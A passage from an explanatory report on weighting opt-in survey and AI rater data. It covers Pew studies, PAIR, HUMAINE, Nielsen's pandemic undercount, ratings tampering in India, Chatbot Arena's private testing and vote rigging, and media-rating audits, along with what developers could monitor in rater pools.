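The researchers tested raking, matching, propensity weighting and several combinations of these. Matching starts with a sample that represents the population, finds the most similar opt-in respondent for each person in it, and discards the remaining opt-in respondents. Propensity weighting estimates how likely each kind of person is to appear in the opt-in sample and gives more weight to the less likely kinds.

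Mercer and colleagues applied each method twice. The first time they used only age, sex, race and ethnicity, education and region. The second time they added party affiliation, ideology, voter registration and whether the person was an evangelical Christian.

| Weighting | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 8.4 |
| Raking on demographics | 7.7 |
| Raking on demographics and political variables | 6.3 |
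| Best method tested, with the same variables | 6.0 |

The choice of variables mattered more than the method. Adding the political variables reduced the average error by 1.4 points, while the more elaborate methods never improved on raking by more than 0.3 points. Even the best weighting removed only about 30% of the original error. Larger samples hardly reduced the error. With raking on both sets of variables, going from 2,000 interviews to 8,000 cut the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the actual error stayed at 6.3.

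Weighting on political variables helped most with questions on related subjects. Questions about political engagement, such as whether people had voted, had an average error of 22.3 points before weighting. Demographic weights reduced the error by 2.9 points, and adding the political variables brought it down to 10.6 points. The same variables made little difference to questions about family and made results on personal finances slightly worse. A rating project should therefore choose its weighting variables for the task, and age and education may not be among the most useful.

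*The most important aspect of a statistical analysis* (2018), a blog post responding to Pew's study, agrees with most of it but defends complex methods such as MRP, which Pew had not tested. It argues that these methods help mainly by letting researchers adjust for more variables. This is compatible with Pew's results, since a better method using the same few variables would still leave out whatever those variables don't measure.

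Pew's 2021 comparison of opt-in and probability-based samples shows that weighting on more variables has limits. Mercer and Lau (2023), in *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, weighted every sample on demographics, volunteering, voter registration, party, religion and internet use. The opt-in samples' average error was still more than twice that of the probability-based panels.

The opt-in errors were much larger for some groups than for others. On the 25 benchmarks available by group, the average opt-in error was 11.2 points for adults under 30 and 10.8 for Hispanic adults, compared with 3.6 for both groups in the probability-based panels. For people aged 65 and over, the opt-in error was only 2.6 points.

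Mercer and Lau suspect that bogus respondents caused much of this error, since they often claim to be young or Hispanic. The survey asked about four kinds of government benefit, and only 0.1% of American adults had received three or more of them in the previous year. In the opt-in samples, 15% to 18% of people who said they were under 30 claimed to have received three or more, as did 16% to 19% of those who said they were Hispanic. Hardly any respondents who said they were 65 or over showed a similar pattern of "yes" answers, possibly because choosing an earlier year of birth meant scrolling further down the menu.

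Kennedy's *Exploring the Assumption That Online Opt-in Respondents Are Answering in Good Faith* gives another example from the same samples. About 4% of Hispanic adults have served in the military, but the weighted figure was 9% in the probability-based panels and 29% in the opt-in samples. Better modeling can help if a sample contains honest but unusual people, but not if the respondents aren't who they say they are.

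Random recruitment didn't solve every problem either. In Kennedy's counterexample, 33% of adults had a retirement savings account, but the estimate was 51% from the probability-based panels and 46% from the opt-in samples.

### Why opt-in polls can do well in elections

Opt-in polls have a better record in elections than these averages suggest. *The Accuracy of Measurements* quotes a 2013 task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, which found that such samples had often performed well in electoral polling, but that the evidence on other subjects was less clear. All three of Pew's opt-in samples also came close to the official result on how people had voted in 2020.

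The best-known success is a study of Xbox users in 2012. According to Mercer, 93% of the participants were men, 65% were aged 18 to 29 and only 1% were 65 or over. But after MRP, the study's estimate was closer to the national presidential vote than an average of ordinary polls was, and its estimates of Barack Obama's share in each state were off by an average of 2.5%.

Mercer gives several reasons why this worked. The researchers knew each participant's party, which predicts votes very well. They also knew from an exit poll of the previous election how party support was distributed among voters. With about 345,000 participants, even the oldest 1% was about 3,400 people. However, the researchers published the analysis two years after the election, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast.

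Surveys that use probability samples can also get elections wrong. Verasight, a survey vendor with a commercial interest in the argument, cites an analysis of 355 surveys from the two months before the 2020 election. The surveys that used probability samples had an average raw error of 6%.

AI developers don't yet have a variable that predicts ratings as well as party predicts votes. Candidates include how often people use chatbots and how much they like long answers. A developer could ask a probability sample of adults about these habits and tastes, have them judge 20 standard pairs of answers, and give its own raters the same questions and pairs. It could then weight its raters to match the sample on habits and tastes as well as age. The weights would help most with judgments closely related to the standard pairs.

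### Weighting the ratings that train a model

In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) applied post-stratification to training data. Their method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), copies ratings from underrepresented groups until the data match the population. A developer could also drop ratings from overrepresented groups, but the researchers tested only copying.

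They simulated raters of two equally common types, using 3,000 tweets that people had already labeled. One type's probability of calling a tweet offensive was 5 to 30 percentage points below the share of original raters who had done so, and the other type's was the same amount above it. A balanced dataset had six ratings per tweet from each type. An unbalanced one had six from the less sensitive type and three from the more sensitive type. PAIR gave the two types weights of 0.75 and 1.5, rescaled these to 1 and 2, and so added one copy of each rating from the more sensitive type.

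Eckman and colleagues trained RoBERTa, an early language model, on each dataset. They measured the gap between the probability the model assigned to "offensive" and the share of the original raters who chose that label. With unbalanced data, the gap grew as the two types of rater differed more. With PAIR, it stayed about as small as with balanced data. But the models' yes-or-no classifications were about equally accurate in every case.

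Suppose 50% of the less sensitive type and 90% of the more sensitive type would call a tweet offensive. The population's figure is 70%, but the unbalanced data give 63%. The verdict is "offensive" either way, so a test that compared only verdicts would miss the error. The error would affect a reward model more, because it learns the margin by which raters prefer an answer as well as which answer they prefer.

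PAIR didn't improve the results for hate speech, which was much rarer in the data, though it showed signs of improvement on tweets the original raters had disagreed about. The simulation was also a favorable test because raters differed only by which of the two types they belonged to, which made the assumption behind weighting true by design. Copied ratings don't add information, so the 12 ratings per tweet in the adjusted data are worth about eight independent ones, and a developer who counted them as 12 would overstate their precision.

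Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used real ratings from PRISM to train Llama models toward the preferences of US adults. They adapted a lottery designed for citizens' assemblies, which selects panels that match a population on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education. They trained one version of the model only on ratings from a panel of 145 raters, and another on ratings from all 1,394 raters, weighted by each rater's chance of selection in the lottery.

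An AI judge then compared the models' answers to 3,000 questions, using principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write. With the largest Llama model, the weighted version beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time, and the panel version beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time.

The small gain from weighting may not come entirely from a better demographic match, because weighting also stopped busy raters from having more influence than others in the same position. The panel produced a larger gain, but demographic balance alone can't explain its advantage over weighting. Sana and colleagues prove that the objective of training on a panel, averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, is the same as that of weighting everyone. They tested only one panel, so its members may have had preferences that suited the questions.

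The panel also shows that a demographic match can guarantee little. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States. A developer who treated it as a sample of Americans would have to assume that a British graduate of a certain age and religion rates answers the way an American with the same traits does.

### HUMAINE

The largest study to weight chatbot ratings in this way is HUMAINE, which Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. All three work for Prolific, which sells researchers access to its participants. They recruited 23,404 Prolific members in Britain and the United States to compare 28 models, and divided recruitment into 22 groups, or strata, defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation.

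Each participant chose a subject and sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once, for at least three turns. The participant then picked a winner or declared a tie on each of four qualities, such as communication style, and on the conversation overall.

Petrova and colleagues analyzed the results with a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that allows ties:

P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

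Here η is model A's advantage for a particular participant, and ν determines how common ties are. The advantage combines the difference in the models' general skill with adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. As in MRP, the analysis pulls small groups' adjustments toward the average. It then averages the adjustments, weighting each group by its share of the population. If older adults are 40% of the population but a third of the participants, their adjustment gets a weight of 40% in the average across age groups.

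Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. But the rankings depended on who was judging. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

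Participants declared a tie in 65% of their verdicts on trust and safety, but in only 10% of their overall verdicts. Petrova and colleagues suggest that everyday conversations rarely test these two qualities, so people have little to compare. Weights can't make up for that missing evidence, so a developer who wants to know which model is safer should give participants conversations in which safety matters.

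HUMAINE's weighting assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics add together, so that being older changes people's tastes equally in every party. Petrova and colleagues checked this assumption using the rate of ties. In the United States, no combination of two characteristics differed from the prediction by more than 2.0 points. In Britain the largest difference was 8.5 points, but some of the British groups were tiny, with only 26 observations from Black supporters of Reform UK.

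A more basic limitation is that everyone in HUMAINE had joined Prolific. Petrova and colleagues criticize Chatbot Arena for relying on self-selected users, but Prolific's members are self-selected too, and they don't list this among the study's limitations. Weighting can give Prolific members aged 55 and over the right share of the total, but it can't show what people of that age who would never join a paid research site think of chatbots. Assuming that members resemble non-members is especially doubtful for older people, since those who do online studies may be unusually comfortable with technology. HUMAINE is therefore good evidence that age matters among Prolific members, but weaker evidence of how the whole population would rank the models.

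### Problems that weights leave in place

If a pool has no raters over 80, there are no ratings from that group to count more heavily. A developer can group people over 80 with people in their seventies, or use MRP to predict the missing answers from other groups, but either approach assumes that people over 80 have no distinctive tastes, which the developer can check only by recruiting some.

Weighting can do harm when raters lie about their demographics. Suppose a group is 10% of the population, but only 4% of raters say they belong to it, and three in ten of those are lying. Everyone who claims membership gets a weight of 2.5, which raises the liars' share of the total from 1.2% to 3%. The group would look correctly represented in the developer's figures, but 30% of the ratings attributed to it would come from people outside it.

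Weighting also doesn't correct careless answers. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) points out that methods for making opt-in samples representative assume that the answers are accurate. In the example with two halves, one careless rater from the second half distorts the weighted result as much as four from the first. A developer with limited time for checking should therefore start with the raters who have the largest weights.

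Weighting cannot recover preferences that raters had no chance to express, such as a wish for a religious answer when every option is secular. The missing options can differ by language. Zhang and colleagues found that models' answers leaned less strongly toward secular and individualistic values in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and that some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi. Developers therefore have to check the range of answers offered to raters in each language.

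Finally, a correct average can hide disagreement between groups. In the original example, 55% of the population prefers X, so a reward model trained on perfectly weighted ratings would score it 0.20 higher than the other answer. But a model trained only on the first half's ratings would score X 0.85 higher, and one trained only on the second half's would score it 0.41 lower. Training every chatbot to give answer X would go against the preference of 60% of the second half.

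A developer could report the two halves separately, let users choose a style, or decide openly that one answer should prevail. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that standard RLHF treats disagreement as random variation around a single shared preference, which makes the conflict easy to miss. The paper adds that preference datasets don't reliably include rater IDs. Without IDs or another way to link ratings to raters, a developer can't weight the data or find out which groups disagree.

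## Maintaining a panel and protecting it from people with a stake in the result

A panel that represents its target population in January may no longer represent it by December if members leave, equipment breaks or habits change and nobody corrects for it. People with a stake in the result may also tamper with the panel. Both problems are clearer in audience panels than in surveys, because audience panels run all year and a lot of advertising money depends on them.

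### Nielsen's undercount during the pandemic

In March 2020 Nielsen stopped sending staff into its panel homes. *MRC Update* (Kenny, 2021), a letter to clients from Nielsen's chief executive, explains that this protected panelists and employees from COVID-19 but hindered recruitment and repairs. Nielsen let existing homes stay in the panel longer than usual. It also changed its rules for excluding homes with suspected faults without telling clients, according to *Nielsen in COVID* (2021), a presentation by the Video Advertising Bureau (VAB), the television networks' trade group.

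The VAB calculated that the number of homes supplying data fell by 20% in a year, from about 36,900 to 29,500. The number fell by 28% among Black homes, 23% among Hispanic homes and 18% among white homes, so the panel's makeup changed as well as its size.

By February 2021, 9,400 homes had alerts that would previously have kept them out of the ratings until Nielsen fixed the problem. TV Technology's *MRC* reports that only 2,400 of them had high-priority alerts, meaning that a fault was very likely to affect the data. Another 3,000 had medium-priority alerts and 4,000 had low-priority ones. Fortune's *A maverick CEO is fighting to keep TV's Nielsen ratings on top* (Tully, 2022) treats all 9,400 homes as having misreported.

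When a meter records no viewing, the family may have stopped watching television, moved out or unplugged the equipment. If Nielsen counts the home as watching nothing, the average falls. In the VAB's figures, the share of panel members who watched no television at all rose from 2.5% to 5.6%. If the whole increase came from faults and empty homes, and these people would otherwise have watched as much as everyone else, reported viewing would be 94.4 / 97.5 of its true level, or about 3% too low.

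Nielsen estimated the error by recalculating the February 2021 ratings without the suspect homes. From this, the Media Rating Council concluded that Nielsen had undercounted total television use by adults aged 18 to 49 by about 2% to 6%. Removing the suspect homes couldn't correct for the families Nielsen had failed to recruit, and RBR+TVBR's *Nielsen Shares With MRC Confirmed Audience Estimate ‘Understatement’* also reports that the Council found it difficult to estimate any further effect from the changes in recruitment and turnover.

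Nielsen pointed out that 93% of the recalculated program ratings for this age group were within 0.02 points of the originals. But for a program with a rating of 0.4, meaning that 0.4% of the age group watched it, a difference of 0.02 points is 5% of the audience.

### Who noticed, and how far they were right

The networks began complaining in the summer of 2020. Their advertising revenue depends on the ratings, and they didn't believe that families stuck at home were watching less television. Nielsen's data also showed streaming on television sets falling slightly among adults under 35, while other sources showed it growing. Nielsen insisted that its figures were reliable. In April 2021 the VAB asked for independent audits, and Nielsen offered only the Council's usual one. According to Next TV's *Summit Preview*, the Council had started studying the panel changes before the networks complained.

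Nielsen resumed home visits in late March 2021. By April 22 it had dealt with 4,681 of the 9,400 homes, and the share of people recorded as watching any television in a week had risen to its highest level in ten months. The VAB presented this as proof that the faults had caused the decline. The timing fits that explanation, but viewing can change within a few weeks for other reasons, so Nielsen's recalculation is better evidence.

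The networks were right that Nielsen was undercounting, but the undercount explains only a small part of the decline. Reported television use among adults aged 18 to 34 fell from 15.1% to 11.2% in a year, a drop of 26%. If the later figure was 6% too low, the true one was about 11.9%, and use still fell by 21%. The comparison is rough because the Council's range covers a wider age group and leaves out the effects of recruitment. Still, it gives some support to Kenny, who told Tully that the networks were using the dispute to hide how quickly they were losing viewers to streaming. Customers who complain about a bad result may have found a real error and may also dislike what an accurate measurement would show.

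The VAB's estimate of $1.6 billion to $2.3 billion in lost advertising needs similar caution. The VAB's table gives those amounts for an undercount of 3.5% to 5% that lasts a full year. But in the *MRC Statement on VAB’s “Behind Billions of Lost TV Impressions” Report* (2022), the Media Rating Council objected that its own figures described only February 2021, which it had chosen because the problem was probably at its worst that month.

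The Media Rating Council suspended Nielsen's accreditation in September 2021. It wanted Nielsen to restore the panel, prepare better for emergencies and explain changes in its methods more clearly. Kenny admitted that the company could have been faster and more transparent. Tully found that no major television customer had taken significant business away from Nielsen by early 2022. The Council's *MRC Reinstates Accreditation of Nielsen National Television Service* (2023) announced that the suspension had ended for national ratings after 19 months, but local ratings remained suspended.

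### Allegations of tampering in India

Indian broadcasters, advertisers and advertising agencies jointly set up the Broadcast Audience Research Council (BARC), which meters television viewing in about 50,000 homes. In 2020 the Mumbai police investigated an allegation that the news channel Republic TV had manipulated its ratings by getting panel homes to keep their televisions tuned to it. According to an opinion piece in The Quint, the case closed in 2024. The allegation remains unproven.

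A second case began in November 2025, when the Kerala Television Federation complained about a BARC employee. According to BARC India's complaints log, the federation alleged that the employee had leaked data on postal codes, taken money from the owner of a Kerala channel and given the owner ratings before their release. Twenty Four, a Malayalam-language news channel, then reported that the employee had received 1 billion rupees (100 crore) to manipulate ratings. Twenty Four competes for viewers in the same market, so it also has a stake in the ratings.

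Manifest Media's *BARC India orders independent audit after Kerala Television Federation complaint* (2025) reports that Kerala's police chief told officers to examine digital and financial evidence, and that BARC hired an outside agency for a forensic audit. BARC's log for the rest of 2025 contains no result. Even an unproven allegation can make customers doubt other parts of a panel. The log also includes letters from broadcasters in Assam and the north-east asking whether the same thing was happening there.

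The alleged leak of postal codes matters because anyone who wants to bribe panel homes has to find them first. Secrecy is therefore a panel's main protection, but some employees have to know where the homes are. BARC India, which then had about 30,000 metered homes, said in its *TRAI Consultation Paper on Review of Television Audience Measurement and Ratings* that tampering had been a problem for the past 10 to 15 years. It complained that no law dealt specifically with tampering, so it had to rely mainly on penalties in its contracts.

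### Why small audiences are easiest to move

Suppose 40 of BARC's 50,000 panel homes watch a small news channel. If someone persuades ten more to watch it, its rating rises by 25%, from 0.08% to 0.10%. For a channel that 4,000 panel homes watch, the same 25% rise would take 1,000 more homes.

Ten extra homes are also hard to notice. In a random sample of this size, chance alone would typically move a count of 40 up or down by about six, so a count of 50 would look like a good month.

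Even fewer homes can change a rating based on viewing time. If each of the 40 homes watches the channel for half an hour a day, the channel gets 1,200 minutes. One more home that leaves the channel on for five hours adds 300 minutes, again an increase of 25%. But five hours from one home is much easier to notice than half an hour from each of ten, so a ratings company should look for homes that account for an unusually large share of a channel's viewing.

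BARC saw the same pattern with landing pages, the channels that appear when people turn on a set-top box. This placement can raise a channel's rating, especially if the channel is small, and India's 2026 ratings policy excludes landing-page viewing.

AI rater pools contain small groups too. If 12 people supply all of a developer's ratings in one language, three friends who agree on their answers in advance control a quarter of those ratings. A developer that looks only at totals for the whole pool probably won't notice the coordination.

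### Chatbot Arena and private testing

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, is the closest thing AI has to television ratings. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. Arena fits a version of the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes and publishes the scores as a ranking.

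*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arena's self-selected voters skew toward software developers. A released set of 33,000 Arena conversations had dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer.

A lot of money now depends on these votes. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) ("Arena's valuation nearly doubles in just ten months to $3.1 billion") reports that Arena's annualized revenue was $100 million by June 2026. Since September 2025, Arena has sold AI developers and other businesses detailed evaluations based on visitors' feedback.

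Singh and colleagues studied records covering two million comparisons and 243 models. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company that enters its own models in Arena. The team found that some developers tested many versions of a model privately and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions in the months before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10.

Testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score can raise that score even if every version is equally good. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap could easily be chance, as Arena pointed out in its reply. But a developer that can publish only the higher score benefits even when the gap is chance. A margin of 20 points corresponds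 to a typical error of about 10, so the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high.

Arena estimated a smaller gain, around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, because more votes reduce the error. It also objected, fairly, that the paper's simulated 100-point gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. New votes after a model's release shrink the gain further. If a score based on 1,200 votes is 20 points too high, another 3,600 votes would cut the excess to about 5 points.

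Private testing also lets a developer release whichever version Arena's visitors like best. When the versions really differ, the winner's lead among those visitors is genuine, so new votes won't remove it. That version may not be the best for people who never visit Arena, though Arena considers this kind of selection a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. In April 2025 Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customized to appeal to human preferences. Arena also promised to update its policies (quoted in Willison, 2025).

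Developers also received very different amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI got 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together got 8.9%. Arena replied that open models made up 40.9% of the total. The figures for open models differ mostly because Arena includes models such as Llama, whose weights are public, while Singh and colleagues count these separately. With those models included, Singh and colleagues' figure is 38.6%.

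To test whether the data help, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data. On 500 difficult prompts from the site, the version with no Arena data beat a Llama model 23.5% of the time, and the version with 70% Arena data beat it 49.9% of the time, though the latter scored slightly lower on a general knowledge test. Arena noted that an AI judge, not visitors, had chosen the winners. The experiment therefore shows that the data improve answers to prompts like Arena's, at least according to an AI judge, but not how many places a developer would gain in the ranking.

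Arena also denied favoring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had published its policy in March 2024. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic laboratories in early 2025, perhaps because those laboratories didn't know about the option or had fewer models to test.

### Vote rigging and Arena's changes

Anyone can vote on Arena, so a dishonest developer wouldn't need to find secret panel homes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes to test vote rigging and found that a few hundred new votes could improve a model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) also found the ranking vulnerable to malicious voting. Its researchers warned Arena in August 2024 and worked with Arena's staff on defenses.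 Both studies used simulations, so they show that an attacker could manipulate the ranking, not that anyone has.

As with television channels, the models with the fewest votes have the scores that are easiest to move. Suppose a model has 1,000 votes, the minimum for a place on the leaderboard, and has won half of them. Another 100 votes in its favor would raise its win rate to 54.5% and its score by about 32 points. The same 100 votes would add less than 2 points to the score of a model that had won half of 20,000 votes.

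Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several defenses since then. In July 2025 Arena strengthened a filter that removes conversations in which visitors try to identify the model, since someone who knows which model it is can vote for a favorite. It also limited the influence of very common prompts, which removed about 10% of votes. In September 2025 it began discarding votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. This filter should catch crude attacks, but Arena hasn't reported how many careful ones it would miss.

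In March 2026 Arena also began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, which should bring in votes from some people who wouldn't have sought out a comparison. These votes had two new biases, toward the answer on the left and toward models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat. Arena adjusted its formula for both before counting the votes in May. It has since added a ranking of AI agents that relies partly on what users do, such as downloading a file or asking for another attempt, rather than on votes alone.

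According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test several versions of an unreleased model, receive the results privately and withdraw a version. Arena also shares conversations from these tests with them. To deal with scores that were high by chance, it now labels a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until enough new votes have arrived after release. But it has not adopted Singh and colleagues' main recommendation, to publish the score of every version tested, so readers of the ranking still can't see how many versions a developer tried.

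### Why decay is harder to discover in a private pool

Television networks and advertisers are both customers for ratings, but networks want audiences to look large because they sell advertising, while advertisers want them to look small because they buy it. An error in either direction therefore gives one side a reason to complain. Both sides are represented on the Media Rating Council's board, according to Research Live's *Nielsen TV measurement accreditation suspended*.

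Arena has some of the same protection. Developers compete for places in its ranking, so each has a reason to check whether its rivals are getting advantages, as the Cohere researchers did. Businesses that use the ranking to choose a model also want it to be accurate. But Arena earns money from some of the developers it ranks, which gives it a reason to keep them happy.

A private rater pool usually has only one customer, the developer. Rivals have less reason to tamper with it because the ratings don't produce a public ranking, and they would have trouble finding the raters. The people most likely to cheat are those already involved. For example, a vendor's employee could sell raters the answers to known-answer items, so few people should have access to those items and the developer should replace them regularly.

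Decay is the greater danger, because nobody outside loses money when the ratings slowly become less accurate. The networks suspected Nielsen because its figures conflicted with other evidence about viewing. A developer may have no such evidence to check its ratings against, especially if the same pool of raters both trains and evaluates the model. If those raters have become more tolerant of vague answers, the model will learn to give them and the raters will approve.

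Maintenance also costs money. The VAB says Nielsen reported saving $100 million during the pandemic, which the VAB attributes to closed field and call center operations. A vendor that earns a fixed price per rating can likewise save money by recruiting fewer replacements and checking less work. The developer may not find out unless its contract requires the vendor to report such changes.

### What to monitor

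A pool's size is a poor measure of its stability. If a pool of 400 raters loses 5% of its members every month and the vendor replaces them all, the total will stay at 400, but only about 54% of the original members will remain after a year. The developer should therefore ask how many people joined and left each month, broken down by language, age and type of work. In Nielsen's case, the overall loss of 20% hid a loss of 28% among Black homes.

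A developer can check whether raters' standards are changing by including the same set of answers in their ordinary work every few months. Suppose raters flag 30% of the set as harmful in January and 24% in July. With 2,000 independent judgments each time, chance would typically produce a difference of only about 1.4 points, or more if a few people did most of the rating.

The next step is to compare raters who took part both times with those who joined in between. If half of the July raters are new and flag 19%, while the others still flag 29%, the change comes mainly from recruitment. If both groups flag 24%, the instructions or the raters' shared standards have probably changed. Each rater should get a different part of the set the second time, so they can't repeat an answer they remember.

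Ordinary work is a poor substitute for a fixed set because the work changes over time. On Arena, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model removed from the site early was never tested on the later mix. When Singh and colleagues simulated four models on changing tasks, retiring one halfway through changed the final ranking.

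Raters who go silent need a separate check. A rater who stops working drops out of the average, so the pool is smaller than its membership list suggests. The problem is worse if the rating form counts every unflagged answer as safe, because a rater who has stopped reading then looks the same as one who has found nothing wrong, just as a broken meter looks like a family that isn't watching. The developer should make raters choose "no problem" explicitly and track the share who flag nothing in a month. If that share doubles, as the share of nonviewers did in Nielsen's panel, the developer should contact a random sample of those raters and test them with a few answers that have obvious faults.

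## Publishing the methods and letting outsiders audit them

A developer can monitor its rater pool well and still give outsiders no way to check what it reports. American ratings companies were in a similar position until the early 1960s, when Congress began asking how they produced their numbers.

### How audience ratings came to be audited

A committee of the American Statistical Association, led by William Madow, reviewed the main ratings companies' methods at the request of a House committee. In their 1961 report to Congress, the statisticians found the methods broadly reasonable but recommended more research on them. They mostly assessed how the companies designed their samples and calculated their estimates.

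House investigators then looked at what the companies did in practice. In 1963 a subcommittee chaired by Oren Harris held public hearings on the investigators' findings, which included problems that a review of written methods could not have uncovered. Some companies had used weaker samples than they claimed or couldn't produce the records behind ratings they had sold.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 1372, The FAIR Ratings Act* (2011), the record of a 2005 hearing, describes how Harris's committee decided against government regulation. It concluded in 1966 that a law would burden the government and probably achieve no more than effective regulation by the industry. The industry had by then set up the Broadcast Rating Council, now the Media Rating Council, which dates its founding to 1963. The council's first standards took effect in March 1964, and that July the Justice Department found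 that its procedures didn't violate antitrust law. AI developers might face the same legal question if they agreed on common standards for rater pools.

A ratings company that wants the council's accreditation must disclose all its methods to its customers, meet the council's minimum standards and submit to audits that the council designs. If disclosure were the only requirement, a company could describe a poor panel accurately and keep selling the ratings. Without audits, customers would have to rely on the company's word, as they did before 1963.

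The way the audits are funded also protects their independence, because an auditor hired by a ratings company would have a reason to please it. In 2005 the accounting firm Ernst & Young carried out the audits under a contract with the council. Ratings companies covered the direct cost, but the council took no other money from them and didn't admit them as members. Its income came from members' dues, and its members include broadcasters, advertisers and advertising agencies. The council now audits about 110 products.

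### The review of Nielsen's ratings in 2025 and 2026

Nielsen's main national service, Big Data + Panel, collects viewing data from more than 45 million households and 75 million devices, such as set-top boxes and smart televisions (Slater-Robins, 2026, *Who's Really Watching?*). It also has a panel of more than 100,000 people, who live in about 42,000 homes according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026).

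The devices record what is on the screen but not who is in the room. Smriti Sharma of Comscore, a Nielsen rival, gave Slater-Robins the example of a television that is on for three hours. A 25-year-old might be watching alone, a family of four might be watching together, or the only person at home might be making dinner. Nielsen uses a statistical model to predict who lives in the homes with the devices, and uses its panel to establish who is watching and to correct for bias.

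The Media Rating Council (MRC) accredited Nielsen's combined big data and panel service in January 2025 and soon noticed odd results. *MRC Releases Update on the MRC-Accredited Nielsen National Big Data + Panel* (2026) reports that impressions, the industry's count of people watching, fell by more than 10% on average among people aged 25 to 54 between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. Some groups were underrepresented in the panel, and the estimates had become more variable.

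People in this age group may really have watched less, so the fall doesn't prove that the ratings were wrong. But the council's audits found problems in the method, and in September 2025 the council told Nielsen that it had to improve in four areas to keep its accreditation.

**An independent source for population figures.** Nielsen weights its data to match national totals, such as the number of homes with cable. In February 2026 it began taking figures on viewing technology from an Advertising Research Foundation survey, which the council audits separately. Using an outside source makes it harder for a ratings company to choose totals that suit it, but the figures can still be out of date. According to PPC Land, this survey runs 10 to 15 months behind. If the share of homes with cable has fallen from 50% to 45% but the weights still assume 50%, cable channels' ratings will be about 11%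 too high (50/45 = 1.11). A developer that weights its raters to match last year's chatbot users could likewise give too much weight to groups that now make up a smaller share of users.

**Better demographic modeling.** Nielsen's model for predicting who lives in a home whose viewing is recorded by a device had predicted older people too often. Suppose a program is on in 400,000 younger homes and 600,000 older ones. If the model labels 15% of the younger homes as older and 5% of the older homes as younger, the count of younger homes will be 340,000 + 30,000 = 370,000. The younger audience will look 7.5% smaller than it is, even though the devices recorded every home's viewing correctly. Adding more devices would not reduce this error.

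The council wanted Nielsen to simplify its weighting and reduce the standard errors of its estimates. Nielsen responded by weighting the panel and device data together more consistently. This should increase the effective sample size, according to PPC Land's summary of an explainer from the VAB, the networks' trade group.

Nielsen had too few Hispanic and Spanish-dominant homes in its panel. The council saw notable progress by January 2026 but wanted more. Nielsen also planned to combine two surveys to estimate how many Spanish-speaking homes there are. It can use that estimate to decide how much weight to give the group, but it has to recruit more of these homes to have more people to measure.

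### Whether the August changes took effect

Nielsen planned to introduce the new modeling and weighting in April 2026, but postponed the changes to August 31 after its customers asked for more time and more data on how the ratings would be affected. The Media Rating Council called these requests reasonable in *MRC Releases Nielsen National Big Data + Panel May 2026 Status Update* (2026) and left the accreditation in place. Advertisers and networks therefore continued to buy and sell ads for another four months using ratings that the council thought needed fixing.

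During the delay, customers could compare ratings under the old and new methods. According to PPC Land, Nielsen planned to release several months of comparisons for the demographic model and the weighting, but only one month for the new count of people watching together. It planned no separate comparison for two other changes to the smart television data.

On August 19, Nielsen (2026) confirmed that seven national changes would start on August 31. On August 31, it announced that changes to its local ratings, including the improved demographic model, were "starting today". It also referred to the national changes and mentioned no further delay. A copy of the announcement published the next day gave September 26 as the start date for the new estimate of Spanish-speaking homes. The August 31 date seems to have held for most of the changes, but the evidence comes from Nielsen. The council had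 said in May that it planned no more public updates unless its audits made one necessary.

One of the local changes shows why customers need to know the rules behind a number. Nielsen used to credit a local station with a viewer in a quarter-hour only after five minutes of viewing, which left out more than 24% of viewing events. It now requires one minute, so a station's reported audience could rise without anyone watching more television.

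Nielsen needed a well-recruited panel even with device data from 45 million homes. An AI company with millions of users has similar data. Its logs show what people typed and which buttons they clicked, but often not who they are, whether an answer solved their problem, or what users who never click think. The company could pay a random sample of users to rate some of their own conversations, use those ratings to correct what it infers from everyone else's clicks, and report how many refused.

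### The limits of a voluntary audit

No law requires American ratings companies to seek accreditation, and the council can't stop them from selling unaccredited ratings. At the 2005 hearing, the council's head, George Ivie, complained that Nielsen had begun selling ratings from new local meters in San Francisco, Washington and Philadelphia before the council had audited them. Nielsen controlled the timing of both the audits and the launches.

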